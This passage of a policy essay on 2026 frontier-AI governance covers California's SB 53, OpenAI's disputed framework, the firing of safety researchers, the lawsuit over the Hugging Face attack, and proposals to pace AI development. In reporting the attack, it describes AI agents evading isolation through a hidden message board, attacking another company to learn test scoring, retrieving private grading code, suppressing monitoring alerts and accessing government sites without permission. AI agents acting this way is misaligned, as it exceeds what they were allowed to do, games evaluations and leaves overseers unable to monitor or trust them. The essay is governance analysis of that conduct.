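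OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with frontier safety laws, including SB 53.

OpenAI may be reading its framework as it was intended. But if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favor when a model is ready for release, it can loosen a rule without modifying it, and so without having to publish a justification. Only the attorney general can ask a court to decide what the framework meant. When he sued OpenAI in November, the two statutes on the first page of his complaint concerned unfair competition and public nuisance.

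### Outside groups that track the changes

The Midas Project also keeps a public log of changes to AI companies' policies and web pages. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would make that clearer on the site.

Comparing saved versions of a page reveals deletions that no company would announce, and anyone can repeat the comparison. But a company can change the wording without changing its practice, or the reverse.

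The Future of Life Institute collects public documents and companies' survey answers for its AI Safety Index, and independent experts then grade each company from A to F in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall. Grading companies side by side also reveals shared changes that are easy to miss in any single announcement, such as the reversal of bans on military uses.

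The grades are less reliable for tracking one company over time. The index used 33 indicators in July 2025 and 35 that December, and some of the reviewers were different. A company's practices could therefore get worse or better without its grade changing. The institute could avoid this problem by having each new panel also grade the evidence from an older edition, much as EleutherAI proposes retesting old models.

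In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the same written commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and to publish their frameworks before a summit in France the following February. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The publication deadline was easy to check. xAI issued only a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the framework within three months. The Midas Project, which graded companies on their Seoul promises, pointed out that xAI missed that deadline too. xAI published the final version that August.

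The promise not to deploy is harder to enforce because each company sets its own thresholds and can raise one while still saying that it kept the promise. The promise also conflicts, at least in spirit, with competitor clauses. The Seoul commitments are most useful as a record of what the companies said in 2024, before those clauses became common.

### Protection for employees who report problems

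Employees often learn before outsiders do that a company is ignoring a document it published. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors every quarter.

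This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who finds a broken safeguard would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

The list of people an employee may report to is just as restrictive. It includes the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with the power to investigate, but not journalists or outside evaluators.

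### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

That omission matters in the case of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, reporting that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. They denied misconduct in an open letter to OpenAI's internal safety and advisory bodies on October 8, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

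Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not identify the information or the policies.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

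The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator more complete information, and a company could enforce the rule more strictly because the information was unflattering. Judging between them would require the messages, the policies and examples of how OpenAI treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 may not protect them for what they told METR. An employee who takes the same information to the attorney general has a much stronger claim to protection. The law therefore offers little security to employees who speak candidly with the evaluators examining their company, although these conversations are one of the quickest ways for an outsider to learn of a problem.

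Whoever is right, the dismissals can also discourage others from speaking. The researchers wrote that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak." OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator, without revealing the disputed material. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

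### Federal power to hold back a model

The US government has shown it can stop a release or reverse one. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

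Under this approach, the federal government can hold back a model, which California cannot do under SB 53 even if the model fails its developer's published standard. But SB 53 makes companies publish a standard, while The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike, or whether the government's standard has drifted so that officials now allow models they would have blocked last year.

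Officials could publish the types of risk they test for, the deadline for a decision and the general reasons for each order, while withholding details that could help someone use a dangerous ability. A stop can also be temporary, as it was when Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. A government that can lift an order within weeks can reasonably act on less certain evidence than it would need for a permanent ban.

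### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

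The suit compares OpenAI's conduct with its public statements that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. Bonta argues that these statements were misleading because the company did not follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If a court agrees, a safety promise could be enforceable in California even if it never appeared in a framework under SB 53.

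The case has already made some information public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. His office had served a subpoena on September 30, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of answering it with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

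OpenAI says California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

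The civil penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but could run into billions if it counted every person who received a misleading assurance. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and these remedies probably matter more than the penalty.

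A court order could stop future steps, but the suit came four months after the attack, and a final judgment may take years. Lawsuits can also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Seeing this, another company's lawyers could conclude that publishing less is safer. Mandatory disclosure reduces the incentive to withhold such findings, but SB 53 does not require most of what OpenAI revealed.

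### Whether early rules would entrench poor tests

The main argument against stricter laws is that nobody yet knows which tests to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence first. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

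Anthropic's experience supports this. If a law had adopted the company's 2023 testing rules, developers might still have to demonstrate a sixfold safety buffer that Anthropic found it could not measure, and run quick biology tests that no longer reveal much about the danger.

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations will become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched next year with a third as many, and the law would not cover the new model. To address this, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would still have to adopt them.

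The objection is strong against a law that fixes a particular test, but much weaker against one that fixes the point of comparison. Suppose a company cuts its testing period from 60 days to 45, then to 30, then to 14. Under SB 53, it can justify each cut against the previous version of its framework, as a reduction of 25%, 33% and 53%. If it also had to compare every new version with its first framework, it would have to justify the third cut as a reduction of 77%. The company could still argue, perhaps correctly, that better tests take less time.

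Such a rule would give companies a reason to make their first framework vague. SB 53 already does this to some extent, because a company can violate only the promises it writes down. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring every framework to cover certain topics, for example how long testing lasts and who can shorten it, while letting each company decide the specifics.

Lawmakers could also change when companies must disclose looser rules. California now lets a company publish a looser rule up to 30 days after adopting it. If the company had to publish the change 30 days before it took effect, except in emergencies, then employees, evaluators and officials could object before the next release. This would add little work for a careful company, and companies could still change their tests, but the final decision would remain with the company.

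## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

California's law leaves each company free to set its own pace. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies said the pace had become too fast. They backed pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. By December, OpenAI had twice paused part of its training and Anthropic had postponed its next large training run. But the companies had no agreement to slow down together, and no law required them to.

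### The attack on Hugging Face

A 2023 open letter asked for a pause on large AI experiments, and by the summer of 2026 the idea had support inside AI companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a petition from employees who wanted the industry to be able to slow down if necessary. Amodei and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, signed it. In July, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

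That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test, and less to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

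The attack did little damage, but it revealed how poorly OpenAI had been supervising its models. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models in training had had access to the message board for months, and OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. Until then, people had mostly debated whether a slowdown might be wise later.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons on September 12 for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier company,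 including his own, should act as if the attack had happened to it.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can use extra time to learn why they do it and how to prevent it.

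His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

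ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the global agreements Amodei had in mind, from most to least feasible. The first would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would require testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The last would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. That history is less encouraging than he suggests, because after SALT I capped missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs could likewise push companies to focus on improving their algorithms.

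### What the other companies endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through."

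Only Altman made a specific commitment that day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A few days later, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved its safety problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

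None of these statements specified how much slower development should be. Companies could support pacing while having different speeds in mind, and a company that had already planned a gap between models could call that gap pacing.

### The White House accord and the hotline with China

On September 29, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which counts four layers of oversight. Internal and external auditors are to review each company's controls.

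The accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House has considered giving it legal force. Its commitments concern how well a company supervises its work, so a company could meet all of them without slowing development. They would help with pacing mainly because auditors who already know a company's systems could better check its compliance with a limit on development speed, if one were ever adopted.

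The United States and China also took a first step that month, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. The White House announced steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking runaway agents for a deliberate attack by the other. It doesn't limit what either country builds, and it works only if companies report incidents to their own governments. That is far from certain, since the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold.

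### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's essay. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18), OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework.

OpenAI said in its post that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, according to *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some of that work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also built a new monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, a considerable expense for a company that lost $12.3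 billion on its operations in the second quarter.

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again in the week of September 21, just after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. It then held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). On October 23 the company said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

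The second pause lasted about a month, long enough to matter in a competitive market. OpenAI was also well behind Anthropic in revenue, and in the simplest race models a company that far behind should be least willing to slow down. Public embarrassment probably helped overcome that reluctance, as it does in the model by Han and colleagues when rivals can discover unsafe behavior.

But outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met its condition for resuming, because it had said it would restart only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards" and had not named the safeguards in advance. Some readers Liu quoted suspected that companies would start blaming safety when training runs had simply gone badly. A company could answer that suspicion by publishing its restart conditions on the day it stops and having an outside evaluator confirm that it has met them.

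### Anthropic's November proposals

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, which Lotz (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei had come to favor legislation, and he set out five principles for it:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
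- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people intervening or understanding the work.
- Companies would have to pace the frontier, so that capabilities do not outrun safety and security.

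He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Federal law would set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and companies would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both conditions.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. After finishing a model significantly more capable than its last one, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The company's researchers would keep working with the older model while others studied the new one. The wait would slow the feedback loop at the point where one generation of AI starts building the next, and it would give people a chance to find a serious fault before the new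 model could pass it on.

However, the phrase "significantly more capable" allows drift. A company could improve its model in ten steps of 3%, each too small to trigger a wait, and end up with one 34% better (1.03^10). A law could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period of its own as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company had decided to require better alignment and better model-weight security than it had at the time. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

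### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues throughout the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

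A rough calculation shows why going six weeks without a new model can set Anthropic's research back by much less than six weeks. If the model would make research 5% faster, researchers would miss out on about two days' work over the 42 days (42 × 0.05), because they would still be making progress on everything else. If it would make research 20% faster, they would miss out on 8.4 days of work at the old pace, which would take seven days to make up at the new one.

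Waiting periods can have a larger effect because they apply to one model after another. Under the same 20% assumption, a 14-day wait loses a little over two days per model. Three such waits have the same effect as the six-week delay, and six have twice the effect. The table gives the AI Futures Project's own median estimates.

| | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
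|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60-to-90-day wait** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates in the bottom row generously assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Those in the top row assume that the 14-day wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. All of them are very uncertain.

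The six-week delay still has value despite these estimates. Its main purpose was to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if powerful AI arrives on nearly the same date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow its progress in a way that a late training run does not. But the delay makes Anthropic lose more ground in the market than the rest of the world gains in time to prepare.

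### Who would check

A promise not to use a model for research is hard to verify from outside, much as satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. Embedded evaluators provide a kind of on-site inspection. Under Amodei's plan they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and he says Anthropic has begun working with some. Diane Vaughan proposed replacing outside observers at NASA every year, which would be a useful safeguard here too.

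Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors answer to the government and can order a bank to change its behavior. His first step lacks that authority, so METR can only report what it finds. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission also has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research speed, and OpenAI dismissed a researcher over how he had communicated with METR. A law could set minimum terms of access and let evaluators report serious problems to an agency without the company's permission.

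Self-reporting is a weaker substitute. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, set out how the company would investigate and disclose cases of models acting against its intentions. The company also released six reports from the previous six months, which is more than most companies publish. But if the allegations in California's lawsuit are right, OpenAI still did not disclose most of its incidents, and nobody could have noticed this without outside access.

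### If one company keeps racing

If all the leading companies agreed to work at half speed and one secretly continued at full speed, after a month it would have a lead worth two weeks of normal progress. After six months, its lead would be worth three months, about the usual gap between the leading American companies. Cheating would therefore be hardly worthwhile if evaluators uncovered it within weeks, but an annual audit would come much too late.

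The companies also need a plan for what to do when one of them cheats. If they all return to full speed immediately, a single ambiguous report of cheating could end the slowdown. Under voluntary pacing they have few other options, since they cannot fine one another. A government could block the cheater's model and let the other companies continue at the slower pace. It would need to control internal use as well as sales, because an unreleased model can still speed up the company's research.

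The biggest difference between Amodei's two essays is that only Anthropic's own commitment was firm in the first, while the November principles would give every American company the same obligations and a penalty for ignoring them. That would change the incentives instead of asking companies to resist them. But until Congress adopts the principles, the incentives are mostly what they were before September, apart from the risk of another scandal.

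Lifland supports the government's power to block models, but he expects bitter disputes over its use because the science of measuring risk is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to define than an acceptable level of risk, though evaluators would still have to check that companies were not counting research as work for customers.

### Antitrust law

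Competitors who agree to limit what they produce are usually breaking the law, because customers then get less choice or pay more. A joint promise to delay better AI models could look like such an agreement. In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause Anthropic had proposed.

Amodei therefore asked for a narrow US antitrust waiver for safety talks. Constantin notes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for such a waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption or a law. The two positions are compatible, because a company can slow its own training without a waiver but may need one to agree with a rival on how much both should slow down.

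On September 18, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. There is little public evidence of such an agreement. The endorsements set no limit or date, Hassabis said the details were still open, and competitors may hold the same opinion without having agreed to act on it. The suit could still discourage the companies from discussing the details of a slowdown.

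Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed a formal exemption, although they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step because companies could learn which conversations are legally safe, such as comparing ways to detect misbehaving agents, without getting a general exemption they might also use to divide up the market.

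The problem was well known before 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to stop, hire a single auditor whose findings would bind them all, or be required to stop by law. The paper names antitrust law as a particular obstacle. Another advantage of Amodei's turn to legislation is that it largely avoids this obstacle, because companies that obey the same statute have not made a deal with one another.

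### China and open-weight models

A law in the United States would not slow Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and warns that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed more than that. Some in Silicon Valley, including former Trump official David Sacks, argue that any slowdown helps China catch up.

If American companies slow down while China does not, they can gain only as much time as their lead before China catches up. For example, if they are six months ahead and drop to half speed, China draws level after twelve months. The Americans will have made six months' worth of progress by then, so they gain six months for safety work. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months and writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, the lead covers at best the low end of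 that range.

Slowing China as well would extend the lead further. In the same example, if China moved at three-quarters of its normal speed, it would take 24 months to catch up and the United States would gain a full year. This is why Amodei combines pacing with strict export controls on chips. But China has less reason to agree to limits while the United States is trying to hold it back.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shorten the lead further. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Once developers release a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and no evaluator can see who is using them for research. At the upper end of the proposed waiting period, an American company might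 be doing research with a model only modestly better than one anybody could download.

Closed companies keep stronger models in-house than they sell, so the true gap is wider than Raschka's figure. Open-weight developers may also depend partly on the leaders' published ideas, in which case they would slow down too. Both points make it easier for the leaders to wait a few months without losing their lead, but they don't help much with a pause of several years.

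### Those who want a full stop

Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because of the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. Critics such as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström think slowing down is not enough and development should stop. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

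Lifland and his colleagues do not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, and they expect the work to need many years of slower AI progress. No country's lead is that long, so they consider an international deal necessary. They would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

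The AI Futures Project also argues that the US government could start requiring companies to pace themselves today, with almost no preparation. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June with little warning.

Whether the plan is right depends mostly on how hard alignment is. If a year of concentrated work is enough, a long pause gives up years of medical and economic progress for little benefit. If alignment takes a decade, Amodei's proposals would delay a disaster by only months. Lifland's order of events also carries a risk, because a pause uses up some of the American lead before anyone knows whether China will negotiate. The United States could ask China first. In 1969, Nixon did not let his negotiators ask the Soviet Union about a MIRV ban before testing was nearly complete. Asking has little downside, though China may not take the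 question seriously while American companies are still developing AI at full speed.

### Who benefits from a slower pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial pressure produces a race to the bottom. He objects that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed to slow everyone down. He thinks governments should take Amodei's warnings just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

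Sacks more bluntly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that if they did not, the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. Both companies have since slowed some of their work, somewhat to their own disadvantage. This counts against the harshest version of the charge, but it does not show that the rules they propose would be fair to newcomers.

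Some of the proposals would favor large companies. Risk assessments and outside testing cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small developers more. The waiting period has the opposite effect, because it restrains companies with new, highly capable models while others catch up. Lawmakers could limit both effects by exempting companies far from the frontier and letting a public agency, instead of the leading companies, decide where the frontier is.

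Supporters of pacing also argue that it would help the industry in the long run. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that success for AI could look like success for airlines, which people trust because they almost never crash. Amodei says that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Some people die when cures are delayed, and Amodei's own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone such cures by months at most. A major AI disaster could delay them much longer if the public responded by demanding the kind of ban Sanders wants.
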